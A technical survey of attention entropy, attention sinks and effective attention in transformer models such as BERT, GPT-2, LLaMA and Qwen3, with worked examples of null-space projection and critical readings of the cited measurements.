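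## Attention sinks and entropy in trained models

Surveys of attention entropy usually examine which words or layers are associated with concentrated attention. Attention sinks make the results harder to interpret, because a head that puts most of its weight on an uninformative token also has low entropy.

### Translation, BERT and GPT-2

Before transformers were widespread, Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, studied a German-to-English system built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. For each English word it produced, the system spread attention weights over the German words. An English noun corresponds to 1.1 German words on average and a verb to 1.2, so attention entropy should be low for both if attention only matches words with their translations. It was low for nouns but higher for verbs.

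The system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average, even though its attention for verbs had higher entropy and differed from human word alignments almost twice as much. For verbs, entropy also had little correlation with prediction loss. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb correctly requires information from other parts of the sentence. They did not test this by removing the extra attention, but their figures show that diffuse attention needn't be a mistake.

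Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through the 144 heads of BERT-base. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention very broadly, typically giving no word more than 10% of the weight. A row of weights like this has an effective number of at least 10, and the head's output is close to a plain average of the sentence's value vectors. Attention from [CLS], a marker at the start of the text, was also broad in the last layer. Its entropy averaged 3.89 nats, equivalent to equal weight on 49 tokens. BERT's training used the final [CLS] vector to judge whether one passage followed another.

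BERT's early layers also contained some very focused heads. Clark and colleagues found nine heads that gave more than half their weight, on average, to the token just before or just after the one being updated. Six of the nine were in the first four layers.

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured attention in GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and some heads gave it more than 97%. They considered this attention uninformative, so before computing entropy they removed the first token from each row and rescaled the other weights. They also skipped rows in which the first token had over 90% of the weight. By this measure, many heads in the first two layers had high entropy.

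Heads with higher entropy also tended to attend to more distant tokens, with a correlation of 0.61. One exception had the longest mean distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, but an entropy of only 0.41 nats, or 1.5 effective tokens. It concentrated on individual words in repeated phrases, which often occur far apart.

### Entropy by layer in newer models

Evidence is mixed for the common claim that early layers have lower entropy than later ones because they deal with local patterns. The broad heads in the lower layers of BERT and GPT-2 are evidence against it. Measurements of newer models contradict it for the first layer, though some support it for the next few.

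Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged attention entropy over positions and texts, using Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, entropy fell steadily from 3.91 nats in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, so the effective number of tokens fell from about 50 to 2.2. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, entropy followed a W shape across layers, with a minimum of 0.91 nats in layer 3 and a peak of 2.25 in layer 8.

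A second survey, *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), found a similar profile in a LLaMA model of about the same size. It used different text, TruthfulQA, which is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Layer 1 had the highest entropy, 2.79, and layers 7 to 10 were also high. Layers 2, 3, 13, 14 and 16 had some of the lowest entropies. In this model, the common claim holds for the second and third layers but not the first.

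Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, calculated normalised entropy for the final token of each input across a wider range of text. Their 11 tasks ranged from school mathematics problems averaging 78 tokens to questions about documents averaging 3,760. In LLaMA-3.2-1B and two Qwen3 models, entropy dropped sharply in the shallow layers, rose and fell in the middle, then rose again before a final decline, and this pattern was much the same on all the tasks. The two Qwen3 models both have 28 layers with 16 heads each, and their entropies were very similar head by head, although one model has nearly three times as many parameters as the other.

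Chen and colleagues also trained a LLaMA-style model from scratch and tracked its attention entropy. Every head in the first layer kept a normalised entropy close to 1 throughout training, so none became selective.

The absolute figures in these surveys aren't comparable, because the texts differ in length and only some of the surveys normalise for it. Comparing layers within one model is safer, because every layer has the same number of visible tokens. Within a model, attention tends to be broad in the earliest layers. The pattern after that varies between models, partly because sinks appear at different depths and differ in strength.

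Sinks can distort other averages too. Dangal and Shakya measured how the average attention weight declines with distance and found a jump at exactly 100 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight there was 3.7 times the average at 5 tokens. They attributed the jump to their sampling, which placed the first token 100 tokens back, and excluded that distance from the analysis.

### The no-op account

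In BERT the main sink is [SEP], a delimiter that marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. A typical input of 128 tokens contains two [SEP] tokens, so uniform attention would have given them less than 2% in total.

When updating [SEP], attention heads gave more than 90% of their weight to the [SEP] tokens themselves. This counts against one explanation the researchers considered, that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other tokens to read. If it did, these heads should have drawn on the passage broadly.

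Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. Their example was a head in layer 8 that links direct objects to their verbs. For direct objects, the head's largest weight among the ordinary words fell on the correct verb 87% of the time. For words that weren't nouns, most of the weight went to [SEP]. The head's attention is therefore very concentrated in both cases, but it reflects a relation between words only in the first.

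Clark and colleagues supported this account with gradients, which measure how much the training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] were very small. They inferred that attending more or less to [SEP] makes little difference to BERT's output. Brunner and colleagues later found that the [SEP] peak largely vanishes in effective attention, which is compatible with this inference.

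The gradient test supports a narrower conclusion than the one they drew. If we change one weight and hold the others fixed, the head output changes in proportion to that token's value vector:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial a_{ij}} = v_j.$$

A small gradient therefore shows that adding more of [SEP]'s value vector hardly affects the loss. But softmax never changes one weight alone. In a running model the head has to change a logit, and then the derivative is

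$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}(v_j - o_i).$$

For the sink S in the four-token example, which has a value vector of zero, the first of the two derivatives is zero and the other is (−0.245, −0.035). Raising S's logit shrinks the output because it moves attention weight from A, B and C to S. The no-op account is right that a sink supplies little content, but the amount of attention the sink receives still affects the output.

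### How a sink forms and what it does

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when its function doesn't apply to the input. Putting it on a token with a value vector near zero adds little irrelevant information to the head's output.

The token also has to be available wherever a head might use it as a sink. In a model with a causal mask, the first token is the only one visible from every position. Clark and colleagues suggested a similar reason why certain tokens act as sinks in BERT. [SEP] and [CLS] are always present and are never masked out during training. Periods and commas, which attract much of the attention in BERT's deepest layers, are among the most common tokens in its data.

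In large language models, the sink appears at a particular depth. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links this to a massive activation, a sudden and extreme growth in a few components of the first token's vector. The paper reports that in tests on web text with Bloom 1.7B and Qwen2 7B, heads gave no attention to the start marker until this activation emerged. The number of sinks in the middle layers then depended on the text.

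A massive activation could produce a sink through normalisation, which transformers of this kind apply to each token's vector before computing its query, key and value vectors. If a few components are far larger than the rest, the normalised vector is almost the same in every text, and so are its key and value vectors. Training can then make the key match many different queries strongly while keeping the value vector small. This would also help explain why Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply in the shallow layers, although they studied different models and did not test the connection.

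Accounts of what sinks do have moved beyond the single idle head. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, review work in which sinks absorb excess attention and switch heads off by driving their output towards zero, though they themselves argue that sinks actively suppress information. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* proposes that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. The arithmetic of a single head shows how they could. If a sink has weight $\sigma$ and a value vector of zero, the head output is

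$$o_i = (1-\sigma) \sum_{j \ne \mathrm{sink}} a'_{ij} v_j, \qquad a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-\sigma}.$$

The rescaled weights $a'_{ij}$ determine the mixture of the other value vectors, and $1-\sigma$ determines how much of that mixture the head adds. With a sink weight of 0.97, a head adds a tenth as much from other tokens as it would with a sink weight of 0.70. Across many layers, strong sinks let each token keep more of its own information.

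This also explains why the same token can seem to do nothing in one experiment and be essential in another. Zeroing the value of an ideal sink changes nothing, but removing its key multiplies the head output by $1/(1-\sigma)$. For S, this is the earlier change from (0.35, 0.05) to about (1.17, 0.17). With a sink weight of 0.97, the output would become 33 times as large. Later layers were trained on the smaller output, so removing the sink can disrupt them even though it carried no content.

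### Entropy with and without the sink

We can separate the sink's effect on entropy in the same way. Let $H'$ be the entropy of the rescaled weights on the other tokens. The entropy of the full row is then

$$H = -\sigma \ln \sigma - (1-\sigma)\ln(1-\sigma) + (1-\sigma)H'.$$

The first two terms measure how evenly the weight divides between the sink and the other tokens. The last term measures the spread among those other tokens, scaled by their combined share of the weight.

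In the example, S has a weight of 0.70. Dropping it leaves 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Their entropy is 1.01 nats. The maximum for three tokens is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, so the normalised entropy is 0.92, compared with 0.66 for the full row. The head looks fairly concentrated when we include S, but it spreads its attention fairly evenly over the tokens that contribute to its output.

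The next table varies S's weight while keeping the other weights in the same proportions.

| Weight on S | Effective number, full row | Normalised entropy, full row | Normalised entropy without S | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 0.95 | 0.92 | (0.88, 0.13) |
| 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.92 | (0.35, 0.05) |
| 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.92 | (0.035, 0.005) |

As the weight on S grows from 0.25 to 0.97, the full-row entropy falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The head still mixes A, B and C in the same proportions, but adds less of that mixture. Low entropy may therefore mean that a head is idle rather than selective.

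Dropping the sink can distinguish the two cases. If S and C exchange weights, so that C has 0.70 and S has 0.05, the full row's normalised entropy is still 0.66. Without S, it is 0.69, well below the original head's 0.92, because most of the remaining weight falls on C.

But the entropy without the sink is misleading on its own when the sink takes most of the weight. In the table's last row, the value of 0.92 describes only 3% of the head's weight. This is why Vig and Belinkov skipped rows with more than 90% of the weight on the first token. Reporting the sink weight together with the entropy is more informative because it shows both how much weight falls outside the sink and how spread out that weight is.

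The largest weight in a row isn't always safe to drop, because it may belong to the token the head needs rather than to a sink. Checking whether the same token attracts weight in unrelated texts helps, but by this report's definition a sink must also have a small effect on the head output, and that can't be determined from the weights alone.

In Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and colleagues found three heads whose normalised entropy stayed below 0.06 on all 11 tasks and four that stayed above 0.5. They describe the low-entropy heads as showing attention-sink behaviour, but also as focusing on tokens near the one being updated. These are different patterns, but both can produce the same entropy. In a text of 3,000 tokens, a head that gives one token 97% of the weight and divides the rest equally has a normalised entropy of 0.05, whether that token is a sink, a neighbour or the answer to a question.

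They then disabled each group of heads and compared the model's scores with those after disabling four other sets of three or four heads.

| Task | Intact model | Low-entropy heads off | High-entropy heads off | Comparison sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.0 | 29.0 | 7.0 | 27.0–37.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.5 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
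| NarrativeQA (long stories) | 13.7 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 12.2–14.5 |
| Retrieval from long text | 81.0 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.0–84.0 |

The model hardly needed the low-entropy heads, which fits the idea that they were mostly idle. But it hardly needed most of the comparison sets either, and each set contains only a tiny fraction of the model's 448 heads.

Disabling the high-entropy heads did far more damage. Chen and colleagues concluded that these heads are hubs for combining information. However, three of the four are in layer 1, and no comparison set includes more than one head from that layer. The damage may therefore come from losing several first-layer heads at once, whatever their entropy. Disabling the only comparison set with a first-layer head reduced the MATH-500 score only to 25. Disabling another set, which contains the fourth high-entropy head, from layer 2, reduced it only to 24. The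 GSM8K score was unchanged in both cases.

### Designs that weaken sinks

If heads use sinks to reduce their output, giving them another way to do so should make sinks less necessary. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned gate, often a number between 0 and 1:

$$o_i^{\text{gated}} = g_i \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

If we remove S from the example and set the gate to 0.3, the head output is still (0.35, 0.05), but the normalised entropy rises from 0.66 to 0.92. Someone comparing the designs by entropy alone would conclude that the gated head is less selective, although both heads add the same vector. A fair comparison has to include the gate in one model and the sink weight in the other.

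Other designs change how the model computes the attention weights. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, describe a model that computes several sets of logits for each head, eight by default, and averages them before applying softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} s_{ij}^{(r)}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of sets. To keep the model's size about the same, each set uses shorter queries and keys. Kobyzev and colleagues treat some of the variation in logits as noise, which averaging should reduce. When the sets disagree, averaging also brings the logits closer together, and that tends to raise entropy. Training can offset this by producing larger logits.

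The Integral Transformer reduces attention to special tokens and punctuation compared with a standard transformer, but doesn't eliminate it. Kobyzev and colleagues contrast this model with differential attention and Cog Attention, which lets attention weights take the sign of their logits. Averaged over layers, 41% of heads in the differential attention model and 50% in the Cog Attention model gave the start marker a negative weight.

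Among models with 125 million parameters, the standard transformer averaged 39.8% accuracy on eight benchmarks, Cog Attention 40.3%, differential attention 40.5% and the Integral Transformer 41.2%. With 1.2 billion parameters, the Integral Transformer scored 48.9% and the standard model 47.2%. These versions use the new attention only in the upper half of the layers. In a separate test, a small model with integral attention only in the lower half scored 39.0%, below the standard model.

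Kobyzev and colleagues take the results as evidence that models should reduce attention to special tokens without removing it completely. The accuracy figures are consistent with that, but the designs also differ in ways other than their sinks, so the improvement may have a cause other than a moderate sink.

They also measured entropy in the small models, using the last token of each of 1,600 samples. The standard transformer had the lowest entropy, Cog Attention and differential attention had the highest, and the Integral Transformer fell in between at most layers. The standard and Integral models can be compared directly because both use softmax and have no negative weights. The difference between them fits the expectation that a weaker sink raises the entropy of the full row.

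The high values for Cog Attention and differential attention are much harder to interpret. Entropy requires non-negative weights, so Kobyzev and colleagues subtracted each row's smallest weight from every weight and then rescaled the row to sum to one. This can make a concentrated row look almost uniform. For example, in a row of 1,000 tokens, the start marker might have a weight of −0.1, one token might have 0.9, and the other 998 might share 0.2 equally. Subtracting −0.1 adds 0.1 to every weight, which gives the 998 minor tokens a combined weight of about 100, compared with 1.0 for the main token. After rescaling, the main token has only 1% of the weight and the effective number of tokens is about 985. The reported entropy for these two designs could therefore be high even if their heads focus on very few tokens.

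## Effective attention: removing the weights that cancel

Brunner and colleagues proved that many different rows of weights can produce the same head output when a text has more tokens than a value vector has components. They then proposed effective attention to isolate the part of a row that affects the output, which entropy can't identify.

### Why different weights can give the same output

Let $V$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the value vectors of the $n$ tokens, each with $d_v$ components, and let $a$ be one row of attention weights. The head output is then $aV$. Brunner and colleagues worked with all the rows at once and included the output matrix, which gives

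$$AT, \qquad T = E W^V W_O.$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $E$ contains the tokens' current vectors, $W^V$ is the learned matrix that turns token vectors into value vectors, and $W_O$ is this head's part of the output matrix. $T$ is therefore $V W_O$, the value vectors after conversion to full length.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. Since $E$ has $n$ rows and $W^V$ has $d_v$ columns,

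$$\mathrm{rank}(T) \le \min(n, d_v).$$

In BERT-base, $d_v$ is 64, because the model divides its 768-component vectors among 12 heads. A passage of 128 tokens gives each head 128 value vectors. At most 64 of them are linearly independent, and the rest are linear combinations of those.

These dependencies let a head trade one token's weight for another's. In the four-token example, A's value vector, (2, 0), is twice B's, (1, 0). The head could lower B's weight by 0.02 and raise A's by 0.01, and its output would stay the same. The change in the weights, (0, 0.01, −0.02, 0), produces a zero vector when applied to the value vectors. All the patterns with this property make up the left null space:

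$$\mathrm{LN}(T) = \{x : xT = 0\}, \qquad \dim \mathrm{LN}(T) = n - \mathrm{rank}(T) \ge n - d_v.$$

Adding any such pattern $x$ to a row leaves the output unchanged, because $(a + x)T = aT + xT = aT$. In the example, there are four tokens and $T$ has rank 2, so its left null space has two dimensions. One is the weight on S, which can take any value because S's value vector is zero. The other is (0, 1, −2, 0), which adds weight to A and removes twice as much from B.

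If there are no more tokens than value components, the value vectors can all be linearly independent. When they are, the left null space contains only the zero pattern and the weights are identifiable, meaning that the head output and the value vectors determine them uniquely. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, checked this in a one-layer transformer they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They cut reviews to various lengths and measured the rank of $T$ in the first head. The rank equalled the number of tokens for reviews of up to 64 tokens and stayed at 64 for longer ones, so the null space was as small as the bound allows.

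### Alternatives that softmax could produce

So far the argument has allowed any numbers as weights. Softmax produces only positive weights that sum to one, and this restriction might have ruled out all the alternatives. Brunner and colleagues proved that in general it doesn't. A change $x$ to the row has to satisfy

$$xT = 0, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 0, \qquad x_j \ge -a_j.$$

The two equations keep the output and the sum of the weights the same, and the inequality prevents negative weights. Requiring the changes to sum to zero has the same effect as adding a column of ones to $T$. That raises the rank by at most one, so the changes that satisfy both equations form a space of at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. In BERT-base, nonzero changes of this kind therefore exist for every text of 66 tokens or more.

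The inequality is easy to satisfy because softmax weights are never exactly zero. A small enough step in any direction keeps them all positive. The largest multiple of $x$ that one can add is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\, x_j < 0} \frac{a_j}{|x_j|}.$$

In the example, the only direction that preserves both the output and the sum is (1, 1, −2, 0). Following it both ways from the original row until a weight reaches zero gives these limits:

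| Row | S | A | B | C | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least weight on A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 | (0.35, 0.05) |
| Original | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | (0.35, 0.05) |
| Least weight on B | 0.775 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.05 | (0.35, 0.05) |

Softmax can't produce the two rows that contain a zero, but it can get arbitrarily close to them. B's weight could be almost 0 or almost 0.35, and the rest of the model would receive the same vector. A weight of 0.15 on B therefore doesn't show that this output required B.

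A very concentrated row leaves less room for alternatives. If $x$ is negative for a token whose weight is close to zero, only a tiny step is possible. When one token has all the weight, $x$ can be negative for that token alone, and the null space may not contain such an $x$.

The proof concerns what one can infer from a head's output. The head still computes one specific row of attention weights from its queries and keys, and Bhardwaj and colleagues objected that a head whose keys have few dimensions may be unable to produce many of the alternative rows.

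### Definition and worked example

Brunner and colleagues split each row into a part inside the left null space and a part perpendicular to it:

$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad a^{\parallel}V = 0, \qquad a^{\perp}V = aV.$$

The perpendicular part, $a^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. To find it, we project the row onto the left null space and subtract the result.

The example's null space contains two perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0, 0) for S and (0, 1, −2, 0) for the trade between A and B. The row (0.70, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05) has a component of 0.70 along the first. Its dot product with the second is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. Dividing by the second direction's squared length, 5, gives −0.04, so the row's projection onto that direction is −0.04 × (0, 1, −2, 0) = (0, −0.04, 0.08, 0).

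| Token | Attention weight | Null-space part | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| A | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The effective weights give an output of 0.14 × 2 + 0.07 = 0.35 in the first component and 0.05 in the second, the same as before. S now has zero weight. A now has more weight than B, because a unit of weight on A produces twice as much output. C keeps its weight because no other token can supply the second component.

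These effective weights sum to 0.26. In general, effective weights needn't sum to one, and some can be negative. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two tokens whose one-component value vectors are 2 and −1. The output is 0.8, and the effective weights are 0.32 and −0.16. The second token's value has the opposite sign to the output, so its effective weight is negative. We therefore can't compute the entropy of effective attention without first altering the weights.

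Brunner and colleagues considered a version that would keep each row's sum at one, but rejected it because it would still include patterns that don't affect the output. They also suggested that the signs of the weights might be informative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that weights are hard to interpret when they don't form a probability distribution.

### Computing it

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, wrote out the algorithm, which Brunner and colleagues had only sketched. They used $V$ in place of $T$. The two matrices have the same left null space as long as $W_O$ doesn't map any nonzero combination of value vectors to zero. The steps below are for one head and one text.

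1. Collect the tokens' value vectors as the rows of $V$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition, $V = U \Sigma W^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the left singular vectors, which are perpendicular patterns of weight over the tokens, each of length one. The singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how much output each pattern produces.
3. Select the left singular vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that produce no output.
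4. Project each row of attention weights onto them and subtract:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{r=1}^{k} (a \cdot u_r)\, u_r.$$

The third step is easy to get wrong. A matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns has only 64 singular values, but the full $U$ has 128 columns. The other 64 columns have no corresponding singular value, and all of them belong to the left null space. Code will miss them if it only checks for singular values equal to zero, or if it requests the compact form of the decomposition, which omits those columns.

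We can avoid the problem by adding up the row's projections onto the patterns that produce output, which gives the same result as subtracting its projections onto the patterns that don't. The example has two patterns that produce output, (0, 2, 1, 0)/√5 with a singular value of √5 and (0, 0, 0, 1) with a singular value of 1. Projecting the row onto them gives (0, 0.14, 0.07, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.05), which sum to the effective attention. This method needs at most $d_v$ vectors, however long the text is.

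In models with a causal mask, unlike BERT, effective weights must be computed using only the value vectors of the visible tokens. Suppose the head updates A, so it can attend only to S and A, and its weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an output of (0.4, 0). If we use the value vectors of all four tokens, the effective weights are 0.16 on A and 0.08 on B, which the mask hides. Using only the visible tokens gives the correct weights, 0.2 on A and 0 on S. The null space must then be found separately for each row, and the first $d_v$ rows may have none.

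Each of BERT-base's 144 heads has its own value matrix, so every text requires 144 decompositions. When Sun and Marasović timed the model on five language-understanding datasets, switching from standard to effective attention roughly doubled the running time on all of them, from 29 to 58 seconds on the quickest and from about 11 to 21 minutes on the slowest. They recommended using a subset of the data for quantitative analyses when speed is a problem.

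Memory matters more for long texts. With 4,096 tokens, the full matrix $U$ has 16.8 million entries per head, but a head with 128-component value vectors needs only 128 of the columns, which have about 524,000 entries.

### When a singular value counts as zero

Computers round numbers, so a singular value that should be zero usually comes out as a tiny positive number. The algorithm therefore needs a threshold. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical computing, estimates rank by counting the singular values above

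$$\tau = \sigma_{\max} \cdot \max(n, d_v) \cdot \varepsilon,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value and $\varepsilon$ is the relative precision of the number format. SciPy, a companion library, applies the same default in a function that returns a basis for a null space. The function finds patterns that multiply a matrix from the right, so one has to give it the transpose of $V$ to get the left null space.

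Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same rule for $T$ but replaced $d_v$ with 512, the number of components in each of their model's token vectors. In their 32-bit format, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00000012, so for texts of up to 512 tokens the threshold was about 0.00006 times the largest singular value.

This default accounts only for rounding errors in the decomposition itself, and NumPy's documentation recommends a different tolerance when the data contain larger errors. Language models often compute value vectors in 16-bit formats, whose relative precision is about 0.001 or worse. If someone converts these vectors to a 64-bit format before the decomposition, the default threshold becomes extremely small, and rounding errors from the 16-bit calculation can be counted as real directions.

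The choice of threshold can determine whether a sink keeps its effective weight. Suppose the value vectors in the example had a third component, 0.001 for S and zero for the other tokens. S would then be the only token contributing to that component, and the matrix would have a third singular value of 0.001. That is far above the default threshold, so S would keep its full effective weight of 0.70 while adding only 0.0007 to the output. Raising the threshold above 0.001 would reduce S's effective weight to zero.

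Effective attention removes a token's weight when other tokens can replace its contribution. A small contribution alone isn't enough. In a text with fewer tokens than value components, a sink can keep all its weight even if its value vector is almost zero. A higher threshold would remove that weight but slightly change the output. The length of this change is at most the threshold, because a row of attention weights has a length of at most 1.

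### The smallest weights that give the output

Effective attention also has a least-squares interpretation. Every row with the same output as $a$ consists of $a^{\perp}$ plus some pattern from the left null space. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their sums of squares add:

$$\lVert a^{\perp} + x \rVert^2 = \lVert a^{\perp} \rVert^2 + \lVert x \rVert^2.$$

The total is smallest when $x$ is zero. Effective attention is therefore the row with the smallest sum of squares among the rows that produce the same output. In the example, the sum of squares is 0.525 for the original weights and 0.027 for the effective ones. Setting S's weight to zero would also preserve the output, but with a sum of squares of 0.035.

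Solving this least-squares problem gives a formula for each token's effective weight:

$$a^{\perp}_j = v_j \cdot u, \qquad u = (V^\top V)^{+}\, o,$$

where $o$ is the head output and the plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also works when $V^\top V$ has no ordinary one. In the example, $V^\top V$ has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $u$ is (0.07, 0.05). Taking the dot product with each value vector gives 0, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.05.

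This formula depends on the original weights only through the head output, so all the alternative rows in the earlier table have the same effective attention, as Brunner and colleagues intended. But effective attention doesn't show which token supplied the output. If all the head's weight were on B, its output would be (1, 0), and the effective weights would be 0.40 on A and 0.20 on B, even though A contributed nothing.

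The same reallocation affects the original row. A actually adds 0.20 to the first component of the output and B adds 0.15, but multiplying the effective weights by the value vectors gives 0.28 for A and 0.07 for B. Effective attention preserves the order in this case but exaggerates the difference, because shifting weight to the token with the longer value vector reduces the sum of squared weights.

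### Results on BERT

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT-base, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for passages with fewer than 64 tokens, as expected from the rank bound. For longer passages, the correlation between them fell as length increased.

The correlation would fall somewhat whatever BERT had learned. At 128 tokens the null space has at least 64 dimensions. If a row pointed in a random direction, removing 64 of its 128 dimensions would leave about half its squared length, and the result would have a correlation of roughly 0.7 with the original row. The falling correlation confirms that the null space matters at ordinary lengths, but the tokens that lose weight are more informative.

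Brunner and colleagues averaged the attention that each head gave to different types of token. Switching to effective attention reduced attention to the sink token [SEP] the most. Its middle-layer peak disappeared, which is consistent with Clark and colleagues' no-op account. A sharp peak for periods and commas in layers 10 to 12 also disappeared, although punctuation still generally received more effective attention than [SEP] or [CLS].

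These averages support the view that BERT's output doesn't depend on a distinctive contribution from [SEP]. They are weaker evidence about individual rows, because effective weights can be negative. An average near zero could mean that the weights on [SEP] were all small, or that positive and negative weights offset one another.

Brunner and colleagues also examined one head from layer 4 on a passage about the children of military families. Most of the raw attention went to [CLS], [SEP] and tokens near the one being updated. In the effective attention, [CLS] and [SEP] had almost no weight, and the remaining weights were more even. The largest weight between two different tokens linked the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. The object of "make" is also "them", and Brunner and colleagues judged that the two pronouns referred to the same people.

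They presented this as a proof of concept and warned against concluding much from one example. Sun and Marasović later confirmed the result for [SEP] on more data, but not the one for [CLS]. The link between "make" and "them" also needs careful interpretation because, as the example with B shows, a token that received little raw attention may get a large effective weight if its value vector suits the output.

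### Longer texts

The null space takes up a much larger share of the dimensions in the long texts that language models now process. With 128-component value vectors and 4,096 visible tokens, at least 3,968 of the 4,096 dimensions, or 97%, are null. Every effective attention row has to lie in the remaining 128 dimensions, so effective attention can take only a narrow range of forms. The share of a row's weight that has no effect depends on the row's direction, so it isn't necessarily 97%.

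If a head gives all its weight to a single token, that token's effective weight is its diagonal entry in the matrix that projects rows onto the remaining dimensions. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix sum to its rank, which here is at most 128, so their average over the 4,096 tokens is at most 128/4,096, or about 3%. For a BERT head reading 128 tokens, the average is at most 50%.

The remaining effective weight falls on other tokens whose value vectors can help produce the same output. In a long text, effective attention can therefore look diffuse even when the head attends to only one token. This effect may partly explain the more even weights in Brunner and colleagues' example. An even pattern of effective attention therefore isn't good evidence that the head drew on many tokens.

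## Tests of effective attention and attempts to repair it

Brunner and colleagues based their claim that effective attention can reveal hidden relations between words on one attention head and one passage. Sun and Marasović tested the claim on more data. Other researchers disputed part of the theory behind effective attention or tried to turn its weights into a probability distribution.

### Attention patterns in five tasks

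Sun and Marasović trained BERT-base on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. Four use pairs of texts. In RTE the model judges whether one text follows from the other, in QNLI whether a text answers a question, in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in STS-B how similar two sentences are. In the fifth, SST-2, the model judges whether a single sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. They trained the models with ordinary attention and substituted effective attention only at test time. The substitution doesn't change the head outputs, so they compared two descriptions of the same computation.

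They described each head by the shape of its attention map, a grid with a row for each updated token and a column for each token it can draw on. Kovaleva and colleagues had sorted such maps into five categories in 2019. In a map with a vertical stripe, many tokens attend to the same one, usually a delimiter. In a diagonal map, tokens attend to their neighbours. A third category combines these two patterns. In a block map, tokens attend within their own half of a text pair. Heterogeneous maps have no simple shape. An image classifier trained on 400 hand-labelled maps then sorted 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The table gives the percentage of maps in each category for raw and effective attention.

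| Task | Vertical | Vertical and diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| STS-B | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |
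| SST-2 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |

On the four paired tasks, vertical maps became much rarer and block maps much more common, but on SST-2 both became slightly rarer. Sun and Marasović concluded that effective attention puts little weight on delimiters and better shows the features a model uses for its task.

The fall in vertical maps agrees with what Brunner and colleagues found for the delimiter [SEP]. The rise in block maps is harder to trust. The classifier was trained only on raw maps, whose weights lie between 0 and 1, while effective weights can be negative. It assigns every map to one of five categories, even a map unlike any in its training data. It also labelled 38.5% of the raw SST-2 maps as blocks, although the block category was meant for sentence pairs and SST-2 has only one sentence per input.

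The projection itself might produce blocks. It spreads a token's weight over other tokens with related value vectors, and BERT adds to every token a vector marking which half of the pair the token belongs to. Tokens in the same half may therefore have related value vectors. One could check this by shuffling the raw weights in each row before the projection. If the projection still made block maps more common, those maps would reveal little about what the heads attend to.

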